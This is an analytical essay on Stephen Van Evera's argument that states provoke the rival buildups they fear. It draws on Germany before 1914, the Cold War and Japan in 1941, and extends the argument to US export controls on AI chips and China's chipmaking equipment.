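# Self-created windows of vulnerability: when a state's own policies provoke the rival buildup it fears

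## What a window of vulnerability is and how a state can create one

A window of vulnerability is a period in which a state's defensive position is getting worse, or is about to, relative to a rival's. Germany's generals thought in 1914 that their country had entered one, because Russia was starting an arms programme due for completion in 1917 and they doubted that Germany could win a war after that date. Part of the Russian programme may have been a response to Germany's own recent army expansion. If so, German policy had helped create the danger the generals feared.

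Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist at MIT, argues that states often create their own windows of vulnerability when they try to become safer and provoke the arms programmes and alliances that then frighten them. The opposing view is that rivals mostly arm for reasons of their own. The same dispute arises today over US export controls, which are rules that forbid firms to sell certain goods abroad or require a licence for the sale. The United States uses them to keep China from getting advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. The question, as with Germany and Russia, is whether the policy has also pushed the rival into building more strength than it otherwise would have, in this case a stronger Chinese chip industry.

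### Windows, preventive war and the security dilemma

The word "window" acquired this meaning in the 1970s. Stephen Van Evera, in *Causes of War* (1999), distinguishes two kinds. A window of opportunity is a period in which a state holds an advantage over a rival that it expects to lose. Germany had one in 1939. Over the previous two years it had spent about twice as much on arms as Britain and France combined, but they had more industry and would overtake it once they mobilised. A window of vulnerability concerns a state's ability to defend itself. Sparta faced one in the fifth century BC, when it watched Athens grow and feared for its own safety. A state that expects to fall from dominance to helplessness faces both kinds at once. The United States in the early 1950s faced only a window of opportunity, because its leaders expected their superiority over the Soviet Union to shrink only to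 parity. Van Evera gives this as one reason why President Eisenhower considered attacking but did not.

Preventive war is a war started now to avoid fighting or bargaining later from a weaker position. Japan, for example, attacked Russia in 1904 because Russian forces in the Far East were growing by the day. A state launches a pre-emptive attack, by contrast, because it expects the enemy to strike at any moment and sees an advantage in moving first. Either side may have reason to pre-empt, but only the declining side gains from a preventive war. The rising side wants to wait and might offer concessions to keep the peace, but the declining side has little reason to trust promises that it will be too weak to enforce in five years. Bismarck, the Prussian statesman who unified Germany, still thought preventive war was unwise and called it "suicide for fear of death".

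A security dilemma arises when steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. This can happen without ill will on either side. Russia reorganised its army in 1910 so that it could mobilise faster. *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914* (Stevenson, 2016) finds that the officers behind the reform had no particular enemy in mind and wanted an army that could operate better in any direction. Planners in Berlin and Vienna mainly noticed that Russian troops would be ready sooner.

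A government that sees a rival arming has to guess why, and two models describe what it might conclude. An MIT OpenCourseWare reading list cites the political scientist Robert Jervis for both. In the spiral model, threats and buildups frighten a rival into matching them, which leaves both states less secure. For example, Germany enlarged its army in 1913, and France responded by lengthening military service from two years to three. In the deterrence model, strength restrains a rival with expansionist aims, while restraint encourages it. Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland in 1938, for example, and within six months he had taken Prague.

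In both models, a government adopts a policy expecting the rival to comply, but the rival does the opposite, according to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. The models differ on which policy backfires, so advice that is sound under one can be ruinous under the other. In further notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, Van Evera uses "spiral" only for conflicts fueled by misperception, and "security dilemma" for those caused by the competition for safety itself. A state can provoke its rival whether or not the rival misreads it.

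### Real, false and self-created windows

Leaders who believe that a rival is gaining strength relative to their own state may be wrong. If they are right, their own policies may or may not have caused the shift. A general staff can find it hard to tell these possibilities apart.

Some windows are genuine and have outside causes. Germany may have alarmed Russia in other ways, but it did not cause the run of good harvests after 1909 that calmed unrest in Russia and raised government revenue. Stevenson writes that much of this revenue went into rearmament.

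A window is false when leaders believe power is shifting against them but the shift is not happening or is too small to matter. In 1870 the Prussian chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke the Elder, thought it better to fight France at once than to wait while the French found more men and better weapons. Stevenson judges that the German advantage had not eroded significantly, and in the opening battles the Germans outnumbered the French two to one. In his lecture notes *Military Power and the Causes of War*, Van Evera calls windows "common in perception, rare in reality".

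A shift in the balance of forces is "too small to matter" if it doesn't change either state's ability to conquer the other. Suppose the balance between two states swings from 1:2 to 2:1. If an attacker can conquer with less than a 2:1 superiority, the swing reverses which state can conquer the other. If conquest takes 3:1, neither state could overrun the other before or after the swing, so on Van Evera's account there is no window, even though the force ratio has reversed.

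A self-created window is a real adverse shift in power that would have been smaller or absent had the state not provoked it. The shift must be both real and provoked. Prussia's victory over Austria in 1866 led France to rearm, and France acquired a million new rifles before 1870. But this buildup did not shift the balance of power enough to matter, so Prussia's window was a false one.

The same test is hard to apply to Germany in 1914. Van Evera calls the German window unreal, while Stevenson thinks that Germany's military advantage really had worn away. If Van Evera is right, Germany had no window and so cannot have created one. He would then need a different best example for his broader argument about self-inflicted danger, or have to settle for the claim that Germany provoked a buildup and then exaggerated it.

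### An example with numbers

Take two states, A and B, with hypothetical strengths of 100 and 80. A feels unsafe and builds up to 130 over two years. B responds with its own buildup and reaches 140 in year five.

| | A's strength | B's strength | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 80 | 1.25 |
| Year two, A's buildup complete | 130 | 80 | 1.63 |
| Year five, B's programme complete | 130 | 140 | 0.93 |
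| Year five, if A had not built and B had stayed at 80 | 100 | 80 | 1.25 |

Suppose that B's programme begins in year two and adds 20 a year. A's planners learn of it and correctly forecast that the ratio will fall from 1.63 now to parity in two and a half years and 0.93 in three. If they also think that war is likely sooner or later, the forecast seems to support fighting at once.

They leave out the last row. They measure the decline from 1.63, a peak that A has only just reached, so they count a loss of 0.70. Measured against the 1.25 that A would have kept by doing nothing, the loss is 0.32, and the other 0.38 is the end of a temporary gain. They also leave out the reason for B's programme. A's leaders know that they built for safety, so B's reply looks to them like evidence of hostile plans. Yet if B is building only because A did, A could offer to go back to 100 if B stays at 80, which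 is a less drastic remedy than war. B may refuse or not believe the offer, but planners who assume that B would have armed anyway have no reason to make it.

How much of the loss A provoked depends on what would have happened without its policy. Suppose B had meant to reach 100 by year five regardless. A's ratio would then have fallen to 1.00 even without A's buildup, so 0.25 of the loss was coming anyway and A provoked only the remaining 0.07. If B had been heading for about 108, A provoked none of the loss, since 100 against 108 gives the same 0.93. If B had been heading for 120, A's buildup left A better off in year five, at 0.93 instead of 0.83, even though B built more in response.

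In the original version, until B passes 104 shortly after year three, A is stronger relative to B than it would otherwise have been, and from then on it is weaker. A government might knowingly accept the later weakness if it had a use for the three years of added strength. And if conquest requires a three-to-one advantage, B's eventual lead of 140 to 130 is too small to threaten anyone, so A's planners see a false window.

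### AI chips and the machines that make them

Computing power is part of the strength being compared between the United States and China. An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations used to train and run AI models, and engineers rate its speed by how many arithmetic operations it can perform per second. The compute gap is the ratio of the AI computing power available to US firms to that available to Chinese firms. It corresponds to the ratio of A's strength to B's.

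A fast processor often sits idle because data reaches it too slowly. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) compares the chip to a factory, with high-bandwidth memory as both the stockroom and the conveyor belt. Ordinary memory sits on separate chips and communicates with the processor through fairly narrow channels. High-bandwidth memory consists of several layers, joined by tiny vertical connections and stacked right beside the processor, where far more channels can run in parallel. It now accounts for about half the production cost of an AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make 97 per cent of it. Freed, Pilz and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Bandwidth Memory* that the complex manufacturing steps take place in a handful of facilities in East Asia. A country that learns to make good processors can therefore still run short of finished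 AI chips.

Chipmaking equipment prints, etches, coats and inspects chips on silicon discs called wafers. The printing step is lithography, in which a machine shines light through a patterned mask to transfer the circuit onto the wafer. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older kind, and the best of them, immersion machines, focus the light further through a layer of very pure water. With repeated passes over the same layer, they can make chips at the 7-nanometre node, the industry's label for a generation of manufacturing that the Taiwanese firm TSMC reached in 2018. Below that, the extra passes cost too much and spoil too many chips, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2025). Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finer patterns. TSMC now produces chips at 2 nanometres.

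Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, has ever built EUV machines for commercial use. Low, Turner and Dean (2026) report in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* that each machine contains more than 100,000 components and that ASML draws on some 5,100 suppliers. Anyone trying to replace ASML has to reproduce much of that network as well as the machine, then spend years adjusting the machine with the chipmakers who use it. ASML shipped its first EUV tool in 2006, and commercial chip production with EUV began in 2019.

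Chinese firms have made much more progress with other equipment. Tom's Hardware reports that Naura, which makes etching and coating machines, was the world's fifth-largest chip-equipment maker by sales in 2025. A Shanghai company began mass production of immersion DUV machines in July 2026, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026).

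China's EUV technology is still at the prototype stage. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025) cites a Reuters report of a machine built partly from old ASML parts, with working chips planned for 2028 but more likely in 2030. A Chinese start-up has since unveiled a 15-watt light source, the part that generates the ultraviolet beam. In *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, Li (2026) estimates that the light source is three to five years from mass production and still needs work on power and long-term stability.

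Low and colleagues use ASML's history to forecast that Chinese EUV machines will reach large-scale commercial use in the late 2030s. The forecast rests on a single precedent, and they acknowledge that China has heavy state support and can copy a path ASML had to find. A month before the report from Shanghai, they used the same method to estimate the mid-2030s for immersion DUV. That estimate and the report can both be right, since a machine leaving the factory is still far from producing 7-nanometre chips in volume, but the EUV date deserves a wide margin of error in both directions.

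## Van Evera's argument that states provoke the dangers they fear

Van Evera's argument about self-created windows is spread across several chapters of *Causes of War* that he wrote for other purposes. Chapter 4 covers windows as a cause of war but has little on where they come from. Chapter 6 covers what happens when conquest is easy, or when leaders think it is, and ends with a short passage on great powers that brought about their own defeat. Chapter 7 applies the theory to 1914, and in the conclusion he suggests why leaders so often misjudge their position. Together, these parts make a plausible argument, but Van Evera tested some of them much more thoroughly than others.

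### Windows in leaders' minds and in reality

Van Evera argues in chapter 4 that war becomes more likely when the relative power of states fluctuates sharply. Leaders who expect their state to decline are tempted to strike early. They also take more risks short of war, since an unwanted war looks less terrible if the alternative is a worse one later. In 1953 a US presidential study group warned that time was working against the United States. It recommended an aggressive political strategy and admitted that this carried a substantial risk of general war. Windows also rush diplomacy, and haste can lead to worse decisions. For the first three days of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, most US policymakers favoured an air attack. They did not work out the naval quarantine that President Kennedy chose until the fourth day.

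Van Evera tests the theory on Japan in 1940-41, Germany from 1933 to 1945 and the United States from 1950 to 1954. In all three cases, leaders became more belligerent when they thought their advantage had peaked. The United States did not launch a preventive war, which he counts as a failed prediction. He estimates that perhaps ten of the wars he discusses would not have started without a window, or the belief in one.

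Those tests concern the effects of windows. Chapter 4 has about a page on their causes. Arms races open windows unless both sides build up exactly in step, because otherwise one side gains a lead and then loses it when the other catches up. Poor intelligence makes this worse, since a government that cannot see a rival's programme responds to it late. Realignments also open windows by moving an ally's strength from one side to the other. So do differences in economic growth, which a government can do much less about. Earlier in the chapter, Van Evera says that diplomacy usually cannot control the forces behind windows, which is in tension with the idea that states often create their own.

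Van Evera ends the chapter by arguing that most windows are imaginary. Large power shifts are one of five conditions that the book examines as causes of war, and he thinks all but one of them rarely occur today. His evidence is how badly preventive wars have gone for the states that started them. France attacked in 1792 and 1870, the United States in 1812, the Confederacy in 1861 and Israel in 1956, all partly because they thought time was against them. In his view, none of them had a window worth fighting over. He counts Japan in 1904, Israel in 1967 and the United States in 1991 as successes.

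A lost war is imperfect evidence that the window was false. A state may really be declining and still lose because it was already too weak when it attacked. Van Evera says roughly this about Japan in 1941. He calls its window large, but not large enough to make war worthwhile.

In Chapter 6, Van Evera writes that great powers are usually safer than they believe, and that when they are not, their insecurity "often grows from their own efforts to escape imagined insecurity". The two chapters fit together if a state first acts on an imagined danger and other states' reactions then create a real one.

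Van Evera argues that frightened states exaggerated their original fears, because they held out for so long once war came. Athens fought Sparta largely for its own safety, yet it lasted nine years after losing its expedition to Sicily. Austria-Hungary's leaders thought in 1914 that their empire was close to collapse, yet it survived four years of war. But both states eventually lost, and Austria-Hungary had German help and then broke up, so its leaders' fears seem less exaggerated than he suggests.

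### Two great powers and six

Van Evera writes in chapter 6 that unprovoked aggressors have overrun a great power only twice since 1789, and that the victim both times was France, in 1870-71 and in 1940. By his count, provoked aggressors have done so six times. He concludes that modern great powers are the main threat to their own security.

He does not list the six. He names five powers that fell to dangers of their own making, and a footnote adds Mussolini's Italy, which would complete the number. On that reading the cases are these:

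| Great power | War | Van Evera's coding | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1870-71 | Unprovoked | France helped start the war |
| France | 1940 | Unprovoked | None of any weight |
| Napoleonic France | To 1815 | Provoked | Napoleon wanted an empire as well as safety |
| Germany | 1914-18 | Provoked | The armistice came before any large invasion of Germany |
| Austria-Hungary | 1914-18 | Provoked | Serbia wanted its downfall anyway |
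| Nazi Germany | 1939-45 | Provoked | Hitler's ideology called for conquest |
| Japan | 1941-45 | Provoked | Japan already had an empire and was trying to enlarge it |
| Italy | 1940-45 | Provoked | By Van Evera's own account, security was not the motive |

The count depends on Van Evera's own judgement of what counts as provocation. He admits in a note that France helped trigger the war of 1870, so one could argue that only one case was unprovoked. In another note to the same chapter, he gives France a share of the responsibility for that war. Reclassifying the war as provoked would make the count one unprovoked case against seven provoked. This would help his thesis, but it also means that one debatable judgement can halve the number of unprovoked cases.

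Other judgements would weaken Van Evera's argument. Napoleon's army occupied Moscow in 1812, and Hitler's overran much of the western Soviet Union in 1941. He may have left these cases out because the invaders lost. Counting them as unprovoked attacks would make the ratio four unprovoked to six provoked, which is no longer striking.

The six cases are also not fully independent, since they come from three wars. Germany and Austria-Hungary fell together in 1918, and Germany, Italy and Japan fell within about two years of each other. If historians changed their minds about the origins of one world war, two or three cases would need to be reassessed.

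A more basic problem is that the count includes only great powers that were overrun. Testing whether belligerence is dangerous would also require knowing how many belligerent powers were not overrun and how many restrained powers there were in all. Van Evera argues elsewhere in chapter 6 that fear for security has driven most wars in history. If fear makes nearly every great power belligerent, then nearly every great power that is overrun will have been belligerent, whether or not belligerence made its defeat more likely.

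To find out whether a state created its own window of vulnerability, researchers have to examine the rival's decisions case by case. Even a perfect count would show only that states which attack their neighbours tend to suffer for it.

### How a fear can produce the danger

The Cold War offers a fairly complete example of the sequence. Van Evera tells the pieces in separate passages of chapter 6.

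1. Leaders exaggerate a danger. In the 1950s Soviet secrecy left US officials guessing about Soviet forces, and they guessed far too high. The results were the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" scares of 1955-60, in which Americans feared a Soviet lead that did not exist.
2. The frightened state arms or finds allies. The United States built more than it needed. By 1961-62 it had an enormous lead in nuclear weapons and perhaps the ability to destroy the Soviet nuclear force in a first strike.
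3. The rival answers after a delay. In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly began moving medium-range missiles to Cuba, within reach of US cities. Van Evera thinks the main purpose was to make up for Soviet weakness.
4. The first state takes the answer as proof of hostility. Kennedy told Americans in a televised address that the missiles could only be there to give the Soviet Union the means of a nuclear strike on the Western Hemisphere.

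The third step is open to dispute, because Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, and historians disagree about how much each motive mattered. But the United States had sponsored a failed invasion of Cuba the year before, so whichever motive mattered more, the Soviet move was partly a response to American policy.

The delay between the second step and the third gives the first state a temporary lead and hides the connection between the two buildups. A rival buildup that begins within weeks of the first state's looks like a reply, but if it begins four years later, under a new government and with its own official reasons, it looks like a fresh decision to threaten.

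Threatened states can also respond by forming alliances. New factories and regiments take years to build, but an ally can add its whole army to a rival's side by signing a treaty. Van Evera argues that neutral states usually join against whichever power seems most threatening, so a state that frightens several neighbours may face their combined strength. He thinks Germany provoked such an alliance before 1914 and then saw it as unprovoked.

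A buildup doesn't always set off this sequence, and *Causes of War* contains a counterexample. US military spending rose from $13.1 billion in 1950 to $46.6 billion in 1954, the largest peacetime buildup in the country's history. Soviet policy became more cautious from 1952, as the deterrence model predicts. Moscow helped to end the Korean War, put up with West German rearmament and agreed to a neutral Austria.

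Van Evera thinks the Soviets became more cautious because Stalin and his successors knew they had provoked the Americans, and so knew that better behaviour would make them safer. A regime that thought itself innocent would see only an unprovoked threat. He adds that a threat works best when the target believes the threatening state has no aggressive aims, and when the target cannot remove the threat by force. The explanation is reasonable, but Stalin died in March 1953, in the middle of the period, and the change of leader could account for some of the new caution.

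### Why leaders miss their own part

If leaders noticed that a rival was responding to them, they could offer to stop. Van Evera's explanation of why they don't notice begins with psychology, most of it taken from Jervis. In *What Were They Thinking?*, his lecture notes on misperception, he summarises the point that states tend to attribute their own aggressive acts to their circumstances and those of others to their character. A government therefore attributes its own larger army to fear and its neighbour's to ambition.

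Leaders also tend to credit a rival's good behavior to their own firmness or skill and blame its bad behavior on the rival's nature. They therefore never learn that they caused the trouble themselves. They also come to see the rival's hostility as fixed, which makes concessions look pointless.

Jervis adds that leaders overestimate how much information the other side shares with them. They see no need to explain that a new programme is defensive, because they assume the rival already knows. They also overestimate how centralised and coordinated the rival's actions are, so a shipyard that lobbied for orders and a general who moved some troops on his own initiative can look like parts of a single plan.

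Secrecy makes these errors worse, sometimes within a single government. Germany's chancellor learned only on 31 July 1914 that his army's war plan began with a surprise attack on Belgium. A civilian leader who does not know what the army is preparing can hardly judge how rivals will see it. Van Evera argues that a rising rival also hides its grievances while it is still weak, because it fears that complaining will provoke an attack. It may therefore keep quiet about the policy that made it arm.

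Some evidence suggests that openness helps. In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union began to tolerate each other's spy satellites. Van Evera reports that American overestimates of Soviet forces then became markedly smaller, as did the unnecessary buildups they led to. Other things also changed in those years, notably the arrival of nuclear forces that could survive an attack, so the satellites were probably not the only cause.

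Armed forces also have an interest in alarming forecasts. Van Evera argues that military organisations want money, size and independence, and he rejects the old theory that soldiers want war. In his view, these goals are easier to achieve if the public thinks that enemies are hostile and windows are large. Military organisations are well placed to spread such ideas because they control most of the relevant information and have great prestige. His examples of soldiers and sailors who saw windows include the British navy in 1898, which worried about the growth of French power, and two US generals in the 1950s.

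Van Evera acknowledges that many militaries, perhaps most, don't fit this theory. German officers since 1945 are a counterexample. So are senior American officers between about 1980 and 2003, who were more reluctant to use force than many of the civilians they worked with.

In the conclusion to *Causes of War*, Van Evera suggests further causes. One is that schools teach a flattering national history in which the country has wronged nobody, and people who believe it cannot see why their neighbours are hostile. Another is that bureaucracies punish those who question a policy. He offers these as ideas for a later book and does not test them in this one. They may well be true, but the psychological findings are better supported.

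### What makes the reaction stronger

In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998), an article drawn from the book, Van Evera explains why offensive forces provoke rivals more than defensive ones do. If a neighbour's new forces can seize territory, a state needs more forces of its own to be safe, and it will tend to infer that the neighbour means to use its new forces. A line of fortresses that costs the same threatens nobody, so the state can respond with a smaller buildup or none.

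The political scientist James Fearon objects to the wider theory on the grounds that easy conquest raises the risk of total defeat in war, which ought to make leaders more careful. Van Evera accepts the logic but replies that there are very few historical examples of policymakers reasoning this way. The reply has some force, but historians of war study the crises that led to war more closely than the ones that cautious leaders avoided, so they could easily miss this kind of caution.

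Van Evera tested whether fear drives armament and found what he calls a faint match between insecurity and military spending. Of the six European powers he compares in 1914, Britain and Italy were the safest and spent the smallest share of national income on their armed forces. But Russia and France spent a larger share than Germany, which he regards as one of the most exposed.

A long delay before the rival responds also strengthens the effect, because the first state builds a larger lead and then has more of an advantage to lose. Governments that hide their programmes to gain time therefore face a sharper decline afterwards. Japan began a secret naval expansion in 1937, and the United States did not respond in earnest until 1940.

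The rival must also have capacity that it isn't yet using. Van Evera does not list this as a condition, but his examples depend on it. For instance, Germany's arms lead over Britain and France in 1939 could not last because the two countries together had 17 per cent of world manufacturing output in 1929, compared with Germany's 11.1 per cent. Provoking a rich and complacent rival is a much bigger mistake than provoking one that is already using all its capacity, which can do little in response unless it finds allies.

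Van Evera thinks that nuclear weapons nearly eliminate windows between states that can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, because neither can conquer the other. His main conditions are that the governments care about their people's lives and understand the situation. A shift in power between two such states could still affect their influence, wealth and ability to fight over a third country, but would be less likely to threaten their survival.

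### Extending the argument to technology denial

Technology denial means withholding goods, tools or knowledge from a rival to keep it from building a capability. Van Evera's argument does not cover it, so applying the argument to denial is an extension. He describes states that frighten others by adding to their own strength, whereas a state that practises denial tries to limit a rival's strength.

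The nearest case in *Causes of War*, the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941, differs in who became vulnerable. Van Evera treats the embargo as opening a window of vulnerability for Japan, which would have run out of oil within two years. It opened no such window for the United States, which had no reason to fear that the embargo would make Japan a stronger oil producer. The United States instead risked an attack by a desperate country, and Japan did attack.

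In the same discussion, Van Evera says that threats are most dangerous when they give the target both a motive and a means to escape them, and this idea does carry over. He calls the American position in 1941 a noose that Japan could hope to cut. Japan cut it by seizing the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. A target with enough engineers and money can instead localize, replacing foreign suppliers with domestic ones. If localization succeeds, the denying state loses its leverage and may face a stronger competitor. Denial opens a window of vulnerability for the state that imposed it only in that case.

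An example with invented numbers shows how much faster a rival must grow for a policy of denial to backfire. State A has a strength of 100 and stays there. State B has 80, relies on imported machines and is growing by 5 a year. A cuts off the machines, and B drops to 50. B then invests heavily in making its own and grows by 15 a year. After three years it reaches 95, where it would have been without the denial. After five it is at 125 instead of 105, and A's ratio to B is 0.80 instead of 0.95, so A's policy has caused part of its relative decline.

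Now suppose the denial raises B's growth only from 5 to 7 a year. B then needs fifteen years to catch up with where it would have been anyway, and A gains a long period of relative strength. If B's growth does not rise at all, B never catches up, even if it has built new factories. Denial has backfired only if the target's total strength ends up higher than it would have been had the target kept buying abroad. A burst of local production is therefore not enough to show that denial has backfired.

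The denial must also have caused the faster growth. If the government had decided years earlier to make the machines itself, the cut-off may have changed little beyond official rhetoric. If it had long held that ambition but its firms kept buying foreign machines because they were better, the cut-off could matter a great deal. Official plans alone cannot distinguish these cases, because both governments would have published much the same documents.

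Even then, the denying state may gain overall if it uses its early advantage to secure something lasting, such as a self-reinforcing lead or an agreement it could not have reached otherwise.

The fourth step of the mechanism could also operate here. Officials who see the target building its own industry may conclude that it always intended to be independent and that they were right to cut it off. They may be right, but they would see much the same thing if their own policy had persuaded the target to seek independence, so they cannot tell from the new factories which explanation is true.

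## Whether the rivals of Germany and Japan were provoked or would have armed anyway

Governments arm for many reasons besides fear of one neighbour. A growing economy brings in taxes that can pay for more regiments, and a lost war leaves officers determined not to lose another. A third country may be arming, or the government may want territory. People who stress these reasons doubt Van Evera's claim that states provoke the dangers they fear. They think a state gains nothing by holding back, because its rival will build on the same schedule anyway and the state will have fewer ships and men to meet it.

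Germany before 1914 and Japan before 1941 are good cases for comparing the two views. Leaders in both countries expected to fall behind their rivals and chose war or the risk of it, and historians have since studied many of the confidential papers from both sides.

### Why restraint might only leave a state weaker

Military Strategy Magazine describes deterrence as being strong enough that an adversary expects an attack to fail or to bring more losses than gains. In this model, restraint can do harm, because a state that disbands forces reduces the losses an attacker would face. An expansionist rival may complain that its neighbour's forces are provocative, but this is poor evidence of fear, because a government planning an attack would complain too.

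John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the rival is unusually aggressive. His theory, offensive realism, starts from the fact that no world government protects states from one another. Great powers can all harm one another, and none can be sure what the others will want in ten years. Each is therefore safest as by far the strongest power in its region, and looks for chances to become so. Such a rival arms when it can afford to, whether or not anyone has frightened it. Mearsheimer accepts that one state's buildup makes others less safe, but he doesn't think a state can escape the problem by building less.

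The United States doesn't fit well with the theory that great powers arm when they can. It had the world's largest economy after 1890, yet Van Evera notes that it kept very small standing forces before the Cold War. Mearsheimer answers that it already dominated its own region and that oceans make distant conquest hard. That may be right, but it means that wealth alone doesn't explain when a country arms, because the country also needs a reason to do so.

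The political scientist Charles Glaser argues that the right policy depends on what the rival wants. The spiral model fits a rival that wants only to be safe, and the deterrence model fits one that wants to expand, which Glaser calls greedy. A rival that is both greedy and insecure is the hardest to deal with, because forces large enough to deter it also make it feel less secure. Where technology and geography allow, Glaser recommends favouring forces that can defend territory but are poor at seizing it.

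Richard Ned Lebow's *Windows of opportunity* (1984) raises a different doubt, asking in its subtitle whether states jump through windows. Van Evera lists Lebow among the sceptics. Two cases support the sceptics. Stevenson writes that Germany and Austria-Hungary were unusually secure between 1904 and 1908, after Russia's defeat by Japan. Germany could hardly have hoped for a better time to fight, yet it did not attack. Britain was declining relative to Germany before 1914, but Van Evera finds no serious British talk of preventive war.

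Yet Van Evera also reports that an earlier book by Lebow found that impending decline was a major motive for states that started several dangerous crises. Perhaps windows seldom make governments plan a war but often make them more willing to risk one. Either way, Lebow's doubts are about how states respond to windows, not who created them.

To find out whether a rival was provoked, one can check whether its programme came after the state's own and what its officials said about it in private. One can also check whether the rival built in years when the state did not.

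### Germany's navy and the agreements around it

The German case stretches over sixteen years, and both sides made moves that the other could call a provocation.

| Years | Germany and Austria-Hungary | Their rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1898–1900 | Germany passes two naval laws to create a battle fleet | Britain's main quarrels are still with France and Russia |
| 1904–07 | Germany challenges France over Morocco | Russia loses to Japan; France shortens military service; Britain settles colonial disputes with France, then Russia |
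| 1908–10 | Austria-Hungary annexes Bosnia with German backing | Russia gives way, then reorganises its army |
| 1911–12 | Germany quarrels with France over Morocco again; both empires pass army laws | Serbia and Montenegro, backed by Russia, take land from Turkey |
| 1913 | Germany passes a second and larger army law | France restores three-year service and agrees with Russia on new railways |
| 1914 | Austria-Hungary passes another army law | Russia approves its Great Programme, due for completion in 1917 |

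Germany's first naval law, in 1898, provided for 19 battleships, and the second, in 1900, doubled the number. Some German leaders expected the fleet to keep Britain out of a European war. Van Evera quotes Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, predicting that the British would ask themselves whether it was safe to act as "France's guardian angel against us". Instead, the British outbuilt the German fleet, launched the much more powerful battleship Dreadnought in 1906, and drew closer to France. Stevenson judges that the naval race was a major reason the British government and public accepted war with Germany in 1914.

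Germany is harder to blame for the ententes themselves, the agreements Britain made with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. The first traded British control in Egypt for French influence in Morocco, and the second divided up interests in Persia and settled quarrels over Afghanistan and Tibet. Neither obliged Britain to fight Germany. Britain had recently fought a costly war in South Africa without an ally in Europe, and it worried about Russian pressure on India, so it had reason to settle these disputes even without a German naval buildup.

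Britain took its first steps towards France mostly on its own initiative, but German policy then did much to turn the agreements into a partnership against Germany. In 1905 Germany challenged France's position in Morocco, partly to show the French that British friendship was worth little. Stevenson finds that the crisis encouraged Britain to strengthen its ties with France and Russia.

Germany's basic problem, the threat of a war on two fronts, was older than the fleet. France and Russia formed their alliance between 1891 and 1894. Germany had made that alliance easier to form by letting its treaty with Russia lapse in 1890, but the naval laws came too late to have caused it.

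By 1914 the naval race was slowing. McTague's *The Land Arms Race and World War I* (1998) compares two 1996 books, one by David Herrmann and one by Stevenson, which both argue that armies did more than navies to bring on the war. The spending figures support them, since Stevenson calculates that the six European great powers spent about 50 per cent more on their forces in 1913 than in 1908, with most of the increase going to armies.

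According to Herrmann's book, France had the best field gun in Europe in 1904, and every other major army hurried to copy it. By 1914 Germany had overtaken France in field artillery, and the French lead in military aeroplanes was narrowing. The states were plainly responding to each other in this arms race, and France often set the pace. But Stevenson finds that most of the re-equipping was over before army spending surged, and that equipment probably made up less than a quarter of army budgets. The main competition was over the number of trained men and how quickly they could reach the front.

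Van Evera argues in his 1998 article that if leaders expect the first weeks of a war to decide it, they keep more soldiers ready in peacetime, because they cannot count on raising an army after the fighting begins. They must then respond quickly to a neighbour's larger standing army.

### Russia's recovery from defeat

The years after 1904 are a useful test because none of the large continental armies grew much for a while. Russia had lost its war with Japan. Four poor harvests followed, peasant unrest tied down several infantry divisions, and half the money for new equipment went to the navy. In 1905 France cut its term of infantry service from three years to two. Germany was spending on ships, and its War Ministry resisted a larger army because it feared that the quality of recruits would fall and that troops would be less reliable against unrest at home. Stevenson writes that evidence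 of Russian weakness undermined those in Berlin and Vienna who wanted bigger armies.

Russia had held back because it was poor and in disorder, although the pattern resembles the spiral model in reverse, in which less fear on one side leads to fewer soldiers on the other. Russia began to rearm when its revenues recovered from 1909, even though the German army had barely grown. This is the best evidence for the view that Germany's rival would have armed anyway, because Russia was rebuilding after losing a war to a third country.

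Germany still had some influence on Russia's decision to rearm. Austria-Hungary infuriated Serbia and its protector, Russia, by annexing Bosnia in 1908. In March 1909 Germany demanded that Russia accept the annexation, and Russia was too weak to refuse. Stevenson finds that this humiliation pushed Russian leaders towards rearmament and the army reform of 1910. McTague notes, from Stevenson's book, that France was partly to blame for Russia's retreat because it had threatened to withdraw a large loan that its Russian ally badly needed.

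The 1910 reform doesn't suggest a plan to attack Germany. The reformers had no single enemy in mind, as described in the first section, and they moved the peacetime army further from the German border. Their plan for the opening of a war was cautious and defensive. The humiliation over Bosnia may have made ministers more willing to pay for the army, but the officers spent the money on improving it generally.

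Stevenson calls Russia's 1910 army reform the best candidate for the start of the land arms race. He also criticises the action-reaction model, in which each side's buildup answers the other's, because it doesn't explain how the first buildup began. Harvests and a lost war in Asia explain much of Russia's buildup. By 1912, however, the Russians had replaced their cautious plan with one for an immediate invasion of Germany and Austria-Hungary, and a general wish for efficiency cannot explain that change.

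### The army laws and the replies to them

In July 1911 Germany sent a gunboat to the Moroccan port of Agadir to extract concessions from France, but most Germans were disappointed with the result. That winter the government moved its spending priority from the navy to the army. According to Stevenson, one argument for the army law of 1912 was that the fleet had failed as a means of political pressure and a stronger army might do better. Military Strategy Magazine lists stepping up an arms programme as a form of armed diplomacy in this period, alongside mobilisations and manoeuvres near a rival's border. An army law passed partly to put pressure on France would give the French reason to worry even if it also had defensive purposes.

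The 1913 law, by contrast, followed a war that Germany had not started. In October 1912 Serbia, Montenegro and their allies attacked Turkey. They won quickly, and Austria-Hungary now faced a larger Serbia on its southern frontier. Russia kept its oldest class of conscripts with the army instead of sending them home, which added 350,000 men. The German general staff had grounds for thinking that Austria-Hungary would be less able to help against Russia. The new law added well over 100,000 men to the German army.

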